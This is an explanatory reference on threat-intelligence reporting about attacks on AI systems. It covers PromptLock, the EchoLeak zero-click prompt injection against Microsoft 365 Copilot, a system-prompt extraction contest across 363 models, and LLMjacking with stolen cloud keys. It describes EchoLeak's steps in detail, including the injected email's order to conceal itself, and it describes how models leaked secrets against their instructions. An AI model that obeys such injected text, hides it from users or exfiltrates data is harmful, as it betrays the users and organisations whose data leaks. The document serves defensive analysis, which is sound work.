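# Threat intelligence reporting on attacks against AI systems

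## What counts as a real attack on an AI system, and how a report on one is made

Threat intelligence is evidence-based reporting on who attacks computer systems, whom they target and how, written so that defenders can act on it. Security firms publish much of it, and government agencies, universities and software companies publish most of the rest. Over the past few years these publishers have begun covering artificial intelligence, and the companies that develop AI models now publish their own reports. Security staff use these reports to decide what to fix first, while policymakers and journalists read them to learn whether people are attacking AI systems in practice or mainly in demonstrations.

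Real attacks on AI systems are not always easy to identify. A laboratory demonstration, a contest, a paid test and a crime can all use the same line of text against the same kind of software, and their write-ups can look much alike.

### Models, agents and injected instructions

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, and people use it through a chat window or build it into other software. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as browsing the web, running code and sending messages.

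Prompt injection is text crafted to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It works because the model receives the operator's standing rules, the user's question, and any accompanying documents as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions to obey from material to process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for example a demand to ignore all earlier rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in content the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never see it. The payload of a prompt injection, which is the part meant to produce the attack's effect, is often a single line of ordinary English.

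Two examples come from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, a Google-owned security consultancy whose testers were working for clients in both cases. In one, the testers put instructions inside an image and displayed it at one pixel by one pixel. The image was effectively invisible to a human user, but the model read the text and followed the instructions. In the other, the testers used a fault in access permissions to store a malicious prompt in a user's profile, and the application's agent then emailed them private data every time that user logged in.

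Attackers can also target something other than the model's instructions. LLMjacking means using someone else's paid or private access to a language model without permission. Model extraction, also called distillation, means querying a model at scale to train another model on its answers. The software around every model also has ordinary faults, some of which have a CVE, a public identifier for a known software flaw. Mandiant's testers found chatbots that let them enter database commands in a field meant for an order number and so pull records from the order system, a technique far older than chatbots.

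### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

In all these cases the AI system is the target. An attacker can also use an AI system as a tool against somebody else, as when a criminal has a chatbot write fraudulent emails, but such use is not evidence that anyone has attacked the chatbot. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) treats attacks with AI, attacks against AI systems and the defensive use of AI as three separate domains.

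Published reports often cover both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, as does MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Mandiant's report opens with hostile groups that use language models. One example is PROMPTSTEAL, malware that queries a model for one-line Windows commands to steal documents. Google's threat-intelligence team identified the Russian state-backed group APT28 using it against Ukraine. The report then turns to the security of companies' own AI systems, where the examples of prompt injection come from Mandiant's testers rather than from observed attacks. A hasty reader could conclude that APT28 was extracting private data from corporate chatbots, which Mandiant does not claim.

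Some cases are both attacks using AI and attacks on AI. Google's analysts observed an actor with links to China who posed as a contest player to get advice from Gemini, Google's model, on breaking into specific software and email services. The actor wanted to use Gemini to attack other systems, but the pretense was also an attack on Gemini because it was meant to get past the model's safeguards.

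### Who acted, with whose permission, against what

The contest was a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which players attack a purpose-built target to obtain a planted secret. This is one of four kinds of event labeled "attacks" in these reports. The four kinds differ in who acted, with whose permission, and against what target.

| Kind of event | Who acts | Permission | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
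| Proof of concept | Researchers | Their own, since the test system or account is theirs | A set-up with no real victim |
| CTF challenge | Players, or a model under test | The organiser's | A purpose-built system with a planted secret |
| Red-team exercise | Testers whom the owner employs or hires | The owner's, within an agreed scope | The owner's system, sometimes the live one |
| Attack in the wild | Anyone outside such an agreement | None from the target | A system that belongs to somebody else |

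A proof of concept is a demonstration by researchers that an attack can work, with no hostile user or real victim. In a typical small example, a cyber-research group at BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, built an assistant on a local model, gave it no real user data, and hid one instruction in a test document about a shop's returns policy. An experiment like this can show that a kind of attack works on a kind of system, but not whether anyone has tried it on a real shop.

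A CTF result is further from a real attack in one respect, because the organiser planted the secret to be found and nobody's business depends on keeping it. A red-team exercise, an authorised attack meant to find a system's weaknesses, comes closest to a real one. Mandiant's testers worked on retail chatbots, invoicing platforms and agents that answered questions about service tickets. When such testers get in, they prove that the client's defences failed against skilled people on that day, but not that any criminal had thought of the same attack.

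An attack is "in the wild" if it is seen outside a laboratory or an agreed test and comes from someone acting without the target's permission. Motive doesn't matter, so a researcher who probes a company uninvited is acting in the wild even if they mean well. If a hired tester's software strays from the client's network into a stranger's, it is an attack on the stranger, who never agreed to the test. What the actors call themselves matters little, as the false contest player shows.

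### How far an attack got

Even a plainly unauthorised attack may have achieved nothing, so this reference measures how far the attack got in each of the cases in the following sections. It uses its own scale, not an industry standard. The scale has four steps, based on what the evidence shows: an attempt was seen, the attack reached an AI system in real use, the system acted on it, and a victim was harmed.

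Suppose a page on a hotel-review site contains white text on a white background instructing any AI assistant that reads the page to email the user's latest invoice to an outside address.

A saved copy of the page, with its source code, web address and date, is enough to establish an attempt, because it shows that somebody put the instruction there. The analyst still doesn't know whether any assistant ever opened the page.

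Establishing delivery requires a log from the assistant's side. The log must show that the assistant fetched the page while working for a real user, and that the white sentence was part of what reached the model. A fetch alone doesn't establish this, because software may strip out invisible text or cut a long page short before the model receives it. The website's own visitor log is weaker evidence, because the visitor's software supplies its own name, and anyone can change that to the name of a well-known assistant. Even a genuine visit may come from a crawler gathering pages for a search index, not from an assistant doing a task for a user.

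Suppose a user asks an agent only for a hotel with parking, and the agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to email an outside address. If the agent's record of tool use contains an email to that address, written just after it read the page, the agent acted on the instruction. If the agent only warned the user about odd hidden text, the warning would prove only that the instruction reached it. If the agent tried to send the email and a filter blocked it, the agent still acted on the instruction, but nobody was harmed.

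Proving harm requires evidence from outside the AI system. A mail server's record could show that the message was sent with the invoice attached, but the user would also have to confirm that the invoice was genuine. The same record from an account that the developer's testers had set up would not prove harm, because the invoice would be fake.

Different parties hold these records. Anyone with a web crawler can find the page, but the company that runs the assistant holds the logs of what the assistant fetched and did, and the user knows what the invoice contained. Outside researchers will therefore tend to report an attack as an attempt even when it went further, and their lack of evidence for the later steps is only weak evidence that those steps didn't happen.

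The scale also applies to other attacks, with some adjustment. With a stolen access key, trying the key is the attempt and the owner's resulting bill is the harm. A honeypot is a decoy server with no legitimate users, set up to record whoever contacts it. It can provide evidence only of attempts, because it isn't connected to an AI system in real use. When the attacker uses a model as a tool, the request to the model takes the place of the hidden sentence, and the victim is usually a third party.

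Whether the actor was hostile, a researcher, a prankster or someone running a test is a separate question from where the event falls on the scale. If the white sentence was an instruction to answer in rhyme, a joke would be the most likely explanation. An outside address belonging to a university would suggest research. The site's own staff might have planted the sentence to see how their booking assistant behaved. None of these clues is conclusive, since a thief can rent a respectable-looking address. The actor's intent also doesn't change the event's place on the scale, which depends on how far the attempt got, so a joke that thousands of assistants obeyed ranks above an attempted theft that none of them read.

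### From records to a named attacker

A report usually starts from telemetry, the records that a firm's products or servers collect automatically, such as requests, pages scanned and files seen. What a firm can see depends on what it sells and to whom. A model developer, for example, sees the requests sent to its own service but not those sent to a competitor's. For agents, the most useful records are often missing, and Mandiant advises security teams to ask developers for them, especially records of the order in which an agent runs its tools. It recommends an alert when an agent reads a database and then immediately contacts an outside service.

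A detection rule will raise many false alarms if it flags a pattern that also occurs in ordinary work, such as an agent looking up an order and then booking a courier. Analysts therefore spend much of their effort discarding false alarms. A scan for hidden instructions on web pages will also catch tutorials that quote such instructions as examples and white text that a careless designer left behind. A firm's headline number depends on how strictly it filters these out, so a reader who has only the final count cannot judge it.

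Analysts group what remains into campaigns, meaning sets of activity that seem to come from one source with one purpose. They look for shared addresses and files, and for similar wording and timing. Matching injected text can mislead them because it is easy to copy and paste. Fifty sites with the same sentence in white text may have fifty authors who all read the same blog post, whereas two malware samples with the same unusual code probably have a common origin, because the code took effort to write.

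Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an activity. Investigators rarely catch attackers in the act (Kuehn, 2023), so they work backwards from indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses, domains or file hashes, that others can search for in their own records. They use these traces to reconstruct the incident, and they compare the attackers' techniques with those of known groups.

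Attribution usually results in a series of judgements rather than one plain statement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists them in *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017): whether the incident was isolated, who the likely perpetrator was, what the motives may have been, and whether a foreign government had a role in ordering or leading the operation. Analysts may be able to support some of these judgements but not others. In the hotel example, they might trace the outside address to a rented server with near certainty, connect the server to a person through a reused nickname, and have no evidence about whether that person worked for anybody.

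According to *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*, an article in the security trade publication Dark Reading, intelligence assessments do not follow the standard of proof that courts apply. A firm may therefore attribute an attack to a government based on evidence that a prosecutor could not use.

### Low, moderate and high confidence

Attribution is a matter of judgement, so careful publishers say how sure they are, and several take their vocabulary from the US government. The primary text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards* dates the first version to 2007 and the latest approval to June 2023.

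The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and ODNI grades it in seven steps, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) through "likely" (55 to 80 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). Confidence depends on the logic behind the judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A report on the hotel page might therefore state that a criminal group probably wrote the instruction, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgement rests on a single domain registration.

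Directive 203 does not define low, moderate or high confidence, although Dark Reading credits it with the three levels. According to a National Intelligence University paper (2024) that uses information up to April 2019, the levels come from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's joint intelligence estimates. When it released an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, ODNI (2007) said that every such estimate now included a text box on the difference between likelihood and confidence.

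Usable definitions are easier to find at a security firm. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts the government's scale as follows:

- High confidence generally rests on sound argument, consistent high-quality reporting from multiple sources, and deep expertise. Few gaps and few assumptions remain, the potential for deception is low, and the analysts have considered alternatives.
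- Moderate confidence generally means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but lacks the quality or corroboration for the higher level. Some of it may point the other way.
- Low confidence generally means that the information is fragmentary, dated, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility, or that the conclusion needs many assumptions.

Sophos adds that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong. *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, bases confidence on sources alone. High confidence generally requires high-quality information from several sources, most or all of them trustworthy, with little or no conflict between them. Under either definition, an AI developer that works only from its own logs will struggle to justify high confidence about who was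 behind an account, however complete the logs are, though the logs can directly establish that the account sent a certain request.

Confidence labels are less precise than they sound. The National Intelligence University found that most US intelligence organisations agreed on the names of the three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, but only some also weighed the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The researchers suspected that analysts defaulted to "moderate" in most products. They also doubted that confidence can be fully separated from likelihood. In their invented example, it makes no sense to forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then state low confidence in that forecast. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) find the traditional discussion of confidence excessively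 vague, partly because of the word itself. Some writers use it for a property of data, others for a quality of judgement that can be measured only once the facts are known.

Trained analysts who draft an assessment together can still have different levels of confidence in the same judgement. In the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election, the CIA, FBI and NSA all judged that the Russian government had aspired to help one candidate's chances. The NSA had moderate confidence in that judgement, while the other two agencies had high confidence.

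When a report on an AI attack states a confidence level, it helps to check which judgement the level applies to. Sophos uses confidence levels particularly for attribution. An analyst can have high confidence that a certain group wrote the white sentence while having no evidence that any assistant ever read it.

### Review, warning and publication

Before a report goes out, the analysts' colleagues should look for flaws in its argument. ODNI's directive gives them a good checklist. Analysts should describe how reliable their sources are, distinguish information from assumptions, assess plausible alternative explanations, and identify what new findings would change their minds. Commercial firms have adopted similar rules. ZeroFox, a security company whose published standards closely follow the directive's wording, promises a repeatable method and an audit trail that reviewers can examine.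 But customers and the public normally receive only the finished report, so they have to trust the audit trail without seeing it.

The firm also has to warn the people affected by the attack, if it can identify them. In the hotel example, they are the company that runs the assistant, any user whose invoice was leaked, and the owner of the site, who may not know that someone altered the page. The firm has good reason to warn them before it publishes, because publication also alerts the attacker. The warning can also produce evidence. If a user replies that the invoice was genuine, the reply is part of the proof of harm.

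Most technical reports end with a list of indicators of compromise, which other defenders can load into their own search tools. These lists go out of date quickly. A file hash, for example, is computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the hash. Google's analysts found an experimental piece of malware, PROMPTFLUX, that prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's source code, which would make any published hash out of date within the hour. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to prioritise looking for suspicious behaviour over looking for known bad files. An exact search for injected text has the same weakness, because an attacker can paraphrase a sentence in seconds.

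### What outsiders can repeat, and what publishers stand to gain

Outsiders can repeat the last steps of this process far more easily than the first. Another firm can search its own records for the published indicators, and a match is independent evidence that the activity took place, though not of who was behind it. Anyone can look up a domain's registration, retrieve an archived copy of a page if one exists, or feed the payload to the same model. Rerunning the payload produces a new proof of concept, perhaps on a newer version of the model, but cannot establish what the model did for a real user months earlier.

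Publishers generally keep the original telemetry, discarded alarms, internal review and correspondence with victims to themselves. Academic work can be more open: Elzer and colleagues released their honeypot's code and a version of their data with the identities masked, so that others can recheck the analysis or run the honeypot again. Governments and firms have reasons to withhold evidence. ODNI explained in 2017 that its public assessment left out the supporting evidence because disclosure would reveal sensitive sources or methods. Security firms have to protect customers' data, and attackers also read their reports. Even when such reasons are good, readers have to take the conclusions on trust. Publishers also share no agreed method of attribution or common measure of confidence, so it is hard to compare one firm's findings with another's.

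Many publishers also stand to gain from what they report. Mandiant sells security tests of AI applications, and its report recommends regular testing and calls it critical. A model's developer benefits from a report in which its staff detect and stop an abuser, but has much less to gain from describing an attack that succeeded against its model. Researchers want citations and speaking invitations, and a real attack brings more of both than a hypothetical one.

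None of this makes a finding false, and Mandiant's report describes a case in which the firm told a client that its fears were misplaced. The company's leaders feared that attackers would steal their model or poison its training data. Mandiant pointed out that the application only called an outside provider's model, so the company had no model to steal and no training data to poison. As an example of the more ordinary faults that do matter, the firm described developers who had stored chatbot conversations in the browser's history. A firm that depended on exotic fears for business would not have corrected the client, although Mandiant also charges for finding ordinary faults.

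Commercial interest probably leads firms to select findings more than to falsify them. A firm sees the attacks its products can detect, and it has most reason to write up those its products can stop. Claims that an attack is the "first" or "largest" need particular care, because they attract press coverage and compare the firm's find with attacks it had no means of seeing.

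## Demonstrations that were taken for attacks: PromptLock and EchoLeak

In late August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware and named it PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment. About a week later ESET added a note to its announcement saying that researchers at New York University (NYU) had come forward with a prototype that closely resembled PromptLock. The researchers had built it for a study, and no known attack has used it.

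### What ESET found

Anton Cherepanov, the ESET researcher who found PromptLock, looks through new uploads to VirusTotal as part of his daily work. Anyone can submit a suspicious file to the website, which scans it with many antivirus engines. Cherepanov said in an ESET interview that he looks for threats that are new or that the engines miss. PromptLock was uploaded from the United States on 25 August, according to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site.

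The program contains English-language prompts in place of most of the harmful code that ransomware normally carries. When run, it sends the prompts to a server hosting gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download earlier that month. The model returns short scripts, which the program runs on the infected machine to list the files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. The model also writes the ransom note. The scripts can differ from one run to the next, which makes them poor indicators of compromise, but the program that requests them stays the same, so ESET could publish seven file hashes, four for Linux versions and three for Windows.

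All of this came from the files themselves, which were good evidence of what somebody had built the program to do but could not show whether anyone had used it. ESET had no infected machine, ransom payment or server holding stolen documents. It knew the uploader's country, but the uploader might not be the author, since victims and investigators also submit files to VirusTotal. Cherepanov told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, that ESET's telemetry contained no sign of criminals deploying the program.

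ESET's post described PromptLock as probably a proof of concept or unfinished work, and said it had not been seen in actual attacks. ESET's press release of 27 August 2025 kept the caveat but added that the threat was "very real". Press coverage was less careful. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* opened by claiming that ESET had identified the first AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", and only further down reported that ESET had seen no deployment. "In the wild" is defensible only if it means that a stranger found the file on a public site.

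Several details in the code pointed away from a working criminal:

- The Bitcoin address supplied for the ransom note appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. A criminal who used it would have sent the ransom to somebody else.
- The function for destroying files seemed unfinished.
- The prompts provided for a personal computer, a company server and a power distribution controller. That is an odd range of targets for one gang, but a natural one for researchers who want to cover different kinds of machine.

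None of these details is conclusive, because criminals also test unfinished code with placeholder addresses. Cherepanov also could not have looked up the prototype on the day he found it, since the NYU team published its paper only that week. The evidence supported little beyond calling the code a "proof of concept or work in progress."

### What NYU had built

Md Raz, a doctoral student and the NYU paper's lead author, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* that his team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. The team had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. NYU Tandon wrote in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that ESET learned of the origin two days after ESET's announcement, but ESET dated its correction 3 September,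 possibly because it took some days to publish it.

ESET said in August that PromptLock was likely a proof of concept, though it did not know who had written it. Its statements don't support later accounts, which tend to say the firm was completely fooled. iTnews wrote that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware from malicious actors, and Raz said the prototype had deceived security experts. Raz also told CyberScoop that coverage had become widespread because the prototype was presented as "in the wild", and he called the upload a stroke of luck.

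*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on three machines: a Windows computer, a Linux server and a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) standing in for an industrial controller. The team prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files for each machine, and each set included ten sensitive files that the researchers had planted. On average, gpt-oss-20b picked out 63 per cent of the sensitive files and the larger gpt-oss-120b picked out 69 per cent.

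The encryption results are a better measure of how close the prototype came to a usable criminal tool. On the server, the smaller model (the one named in ESET's samples) produced encryption code that ran in eight of ten trials, but only one of those eight implemented the cipher correctly. Such errors matter because a gang that cannot restore files has little to offer in exchange for a ransom. Raz and colleagues say that an attacker could usually adjust the decryption program to match the mistake, though in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable. The larger model got the cipher right every time but often refused to open private files, so that step succeeded in only 10 to 40 per cent of its trials, depending on the machine.

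The researchers started every trial on a machine they had already infected. They did not model how an attacker would get in, negotiate or collect payment, and the prototype could not spread to other machines or survive a clean-up. Their estimate of about $0.70 per attack, at commercial model prices, therefore covers only the middle of a ransomware operation.

Their paper states that they released no usable samples and never deployed the program outside controlled test environments. iTnews also reported that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory. Cherepanov could still obtain the program from VirusTotal and extract its prompts, and he pointed out that an attacker could connect it to a model server elsewhere. The team did withhold other material, including scripts and records of requests to the model.

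The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in its public monitor of AI events, accurately classes PromptLock as a hazard rather than an incident, because no harm had occurred. Other reports dropped this distinction. ESET's threat report on the second half of 2025 cited the discovery as the moment AI-powered malware "moved from theory to reality". Digital Watch's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat*, drawing on that report, then called AI-driven malware an active threat and gave PromptLock as its example. PromptLock may still be the "first" program of its type, as ESET claimed, but that does not make it the first crime of its type.

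### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft's assistant

EchoLeak was a real flaw in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their own emails and files. Copilot retrieves the items that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, and some of those items may come from outsiders. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak a company's data.

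Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' publication. Both work at George Washington University, and neither took part in the discovery. It has five steps:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request to the recipient. Microsoft's detector for injected prompts lets it through.
2. Later, the recipient asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
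3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information it can find into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary links but missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The answer presents the address as the location of an image, so the recipient's software tries to load it automatically.
5. The software blocks images from unknown sites, so the address runs through a Microsoft Teams service that it trusts. That service contacts the attacker's server and hands over the information as part of the address.

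This is a "zero-click" attack, meaning the victim does not have to open a link or an attachment. The victim only has to use Copilot in the ordinary course of work.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs released its research. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI attack* reported a stronger claim from Microsoft, that bad actors did not access sensitive user data.

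The lack of evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak does not show that nobody did, because few victims would have had anything to report. The injected text included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, and a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft runs both Copilot and the Teams service, so it is far better placed than any outsider to search for traces, but it also has an obvious interest in finding none. Based on the public evidence, it is most likely that only researchers ever used the flaw, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

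According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability discovered. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, called it an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. In those earlier attacks, a model hides private data in a link and the user clicks it, a step that EchoLeak removed.

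### "Real-world" product, or real-world attacker

The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production LLM system. Security researchers would readily understand that an exploit is a working method of using a flaw, whoever devised it, and that "real-world" describes Copilot, which is a production system because customers use it, unlike a model set up for an experiment. Most other readers would take a real-world exploit to mean something that a criminal has done to a victim.

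The body of the paper makes it easier to mistake the demonstration for an attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production system, and they describe "the adversary" in the past tense, as if a crime had taken place. But in their timeline they credit Aim Labs with the working attack and record no exploitation in the wild, and they conclude that private disclosure prevented harm.

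By the following summer, at least one paper had presented EchoLeak as a real attack. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit the memory of AI agents, describes it as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration from a production environment". That contradicts both Microsoft's statement and Reddy and Gujral's timeline. The quickest way for a reader to tell a demonstration from an attack here is to ask who sent the email. In every documented use of EchoLeak, a researcher sent it. The CVE number isn't evidence of an attack, because a flaw can receive one whether or not anyone has used it maliciously.

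### A contest with 363 models

Readers can make a similar mistake with the numbers in CTF studies. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 language models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. Each model's system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer writes, contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to talk the model into revealing the code. The researchers counted a capture when the exact code appeared in a reply.

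They captured the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent had not been shown to be resistant, since they discarded 17 models and another 50 were still pending when they wrote up the results. Including four models released after they fixed the list, they made 300 captures. Of these, 170 involved switching to a language other than English, most often French.

The 82 per cent is a share of models, not of attempts. Serpa and colleagues counted each model once, at its first capture, so a model that refused many times before complying scores the same as one that complied immediately. They write that a capture shows a model ranked a user's request above its system instruction at least once, and they do not claim that the model would consistently leak sensitive data.

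Even with a rate per attempt, a company could not estimate how often it would lose secrets. That depends on how many people attack applications like its own, how hard they try, whether its system prompt contains anything worth stealing, and whether other software checks the model's replies before they go out. For example, a model that reveals a secret once in ten thousand attempts will lose about a hundred secrets to a million attempts, while a model that always reveals them will lose none if nobody attacks. The contest fixed all of these conditions. An attacker was always present and knew that a secret existed, and no other software checked the model's replies. The catalogue also gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with millions of users.

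The paper's introduction also lists attacks and demonstrations together, so counting every entry as an attack would overstate how many attacks there were. Among the "incidents", Serpa and colleagues include an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to state-sponsored hackers, and a car dealership's chatbot that a customer persuaded to "sell" a car for a dollar. They also list demonstrations by security firms against GitHub and Slack, and an academic test that found 31 of 36 commercial applications vulnerable.

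### Where the three cases stand

None of the three reaches even the lowest of this reference's steps of evidence, an attempt in the wild. The steps do not measure what each achieved in its own test.

| Case | Furthest point in the test | Seen in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | The model wrote harmful scripts, and the program ran them on the researchers' own machines | No attempt; ESET found files, not an attack |
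| EchoLeak | Copilot, a product in real use, followed the researchers' instructions | No known attempt, on Microsoft's word |
| Serpa and colleagues' contest | 296 models revealed a worthless planted code | Outside the study's scope |

EchoLeak deserves the most weight of the three because the researchers defeated the defences Microsoft had deployed to protect a commercial product. The contest tested models without such defences, and the NYU team supplied both the attacking program and its target.

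### The case for demonstrations

Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in Copilot before the method became public. If it had waited for proof of an attack, that proof would have been some company's leaked files, and the company might never have noticed the loss. Reddy and Gujral could also use the finding to show which safeguards had failed and how to strengthen them, for instance by separating outsiders' emails from internal documents in the model's input.

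PromptLock also had practical value. Raz said the prototype evaded all the major antivirus products when his team uploaded it, and ESET now has a named detection for it. In a monitored run on the test server, his team also found none of the heavy disk activity that often gives ransomware away, because the program targeted a few valuable files instead of the whole disk. They suggest that defenders watch access to sensitive files, plant decoy files and restrict which programs may contact a language model. Serpa and colleagues' advice to keep secrets out of system prompts is easy to follow and applies no matter how rare real attackers are.

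A demonstration can also anticipate what criminals do. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* presents Google's later sightings of malware that calls a model while running as confirmation that attackers are building tools like PromptLock. The sightings support the NYU team's judgement that the threat was plausible, but PromptLock was still a demonstration, and the sightings don't show that anybody copied it.

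Demonstrations are much less useful for deciding what to deal with first. A security team that spent the last week of August 2025 searching its network for PromptLock's hashes was looking for a university's test files. That same week, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and extort them. According to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*, some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

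## Stolen access to language models: from Sysdig's first report to Microsoft's lawsuit

In May 2024 Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software, reported that intruders were using stolen cloud credentials to look for language models that somebody else paid for, a practice it named LLMjacking. That December Microsoft sued a group that it accused of running a business based on the same idea. Unlike PromptLock and EchoLeak, both cases involved strangers who acted without permission. Sysdig published log entries as evidence, while Microsoft made its accusations in court.

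Companies usually rent language models and pay by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. Their software identifies itself to the provider with a credential such as an API key, a long string of characters. Anyone who copies the key can use the model, and the provider bills the key's owner.

### How intruders check a stolen key

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), Sysdig's first report on the subject, traces the theft to a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a popular toolkit for building websites. That version had a flaw, CVE-2021-3129, that had been public for about three years. The intruders broke in, copied cloud credentials and used them to enter an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, where they tried to reach Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out several companies' models. Sysdig also found the script behind the requests, which could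 test credentials against ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI.

The script checked credentials by sending Bedrock a request that was valid except for one impossible setting, a maximum answer length of minus one token. Bedrock would deny access if the credentials didn't permit use of the model, and otherwise return an error about the setting. That error showed the intruders that the credentials worked and that the owner had switched the model on. Because the model generated no text, the check left no strange conversation for the owner to find.

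The failed request left an entry in CloudTrail, the AWS log of account activity. The entry in Sysdig's report shows the caller's address, the name of the calling software, the model requested and the error. Sysdig published a detection rule that flags any Bedrock model request ending in this type of error. A developer who mistypes a setting would trigger the same rule, so a single alert is weak evidence of an attack.

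A second command in the logs is more suspicious, because an ordinary chatbot application would have almost no reason to run it. The intruders used it to check whether the account kept copies of prompts and answers, which a thief would want to know. CloudTrail does not keep these copies, so an owner who wants them has to turn on separate logging.

### Signs of a proxy, and the inference of resale

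Brucato writes that the attackers intended to sell access to other criminals. His evidence is indirect and concerns a reverse proxy, a server that relays requests between users and a service. Someone with a pool of stolen keys can put them behind a proxy and let many people use the models without revealing the keys.

Sysdig saw two traces of such a proxy. The key-checking code referred to an open-source program called OAI Reverse Proxy, and software with a matching name tried to use the models during the attack. Sysdig did not report a price, a payment or a customer. Its report includes pictures of a proxy that its researchers found running on the internet, displaying token counts and costs, but Brucato says no evidence links that server to the attack.

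Resale was a reasonable inference in May 2024, since a tool for managing many keys is most useful to someone with many users. But a group of friends sharing stolen keys for free would leave the same traces, and Brucato himself allows for another motive, extracting the models' training data.

### Forty-six thousand dollars a day

The most quotable number in the report is the possible cost to a victim, more than $46,000 a day. Brucato calculated it from list prices and limits, not from a bill. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per thousand tokens of input and $0.024 per thousand tokens of output, and he took the average, $0.016. AWS allowed up to 500,000 tokens a minute, and he assumed that the attacker would use the full allowance in four AWS regions:

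500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

The average assumes equal amounts of input and output. The same formula gives $23,040 for input alone and $69,120 for output alone. These differences matter less than the assumption that an attacker runs at the limit in all four regions, every minute of the day, before anyone notices. Brucato acknowledges that this is the worst case. The figure is sensible for a company deciding where to set a spending alarm, but it doesn't estimate what a typical victim loses.

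It is unclear whether this attack had a victim who had to pay for it. Brucato names none, and he writes that Sysdig used both available methods of logging prompts "in our setup". That suggests Sysdig controlled at least one of the accounts and was watching intruders in it. If so, the intruders were real and had no permission, but any cost fell on Sysdig, which had chosen to let them continue. The first report is good evidence that attackers tried to use other people's access, but much weaker evidence that they caused harm.

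### What people did with the stolen access

Sysdig continued monitoring and in September published *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), which reports a tenfold rise in model requests during July. Attackers normally made hundreds of requests a day. Of the more than 85,000 requests they made over several months, about nine in ten came on two days, with 61,000 within three hours on 11 July and 15,000 on 24 July.

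One person with an automated script could cause a burst like that, so the tenfold rise shows how fast an attacker can spend someone else's money, but not that ten times as many people had taken up the practice. Sysdig also reports that the number of internet addresses involved doubled. This is a better sign of spread, although one attacker can use many addresses. Its chart of addresses covers a single set of credentials. Most owners would have cancelled credentials under attack for that long, which again suggests an account kept open for observation.

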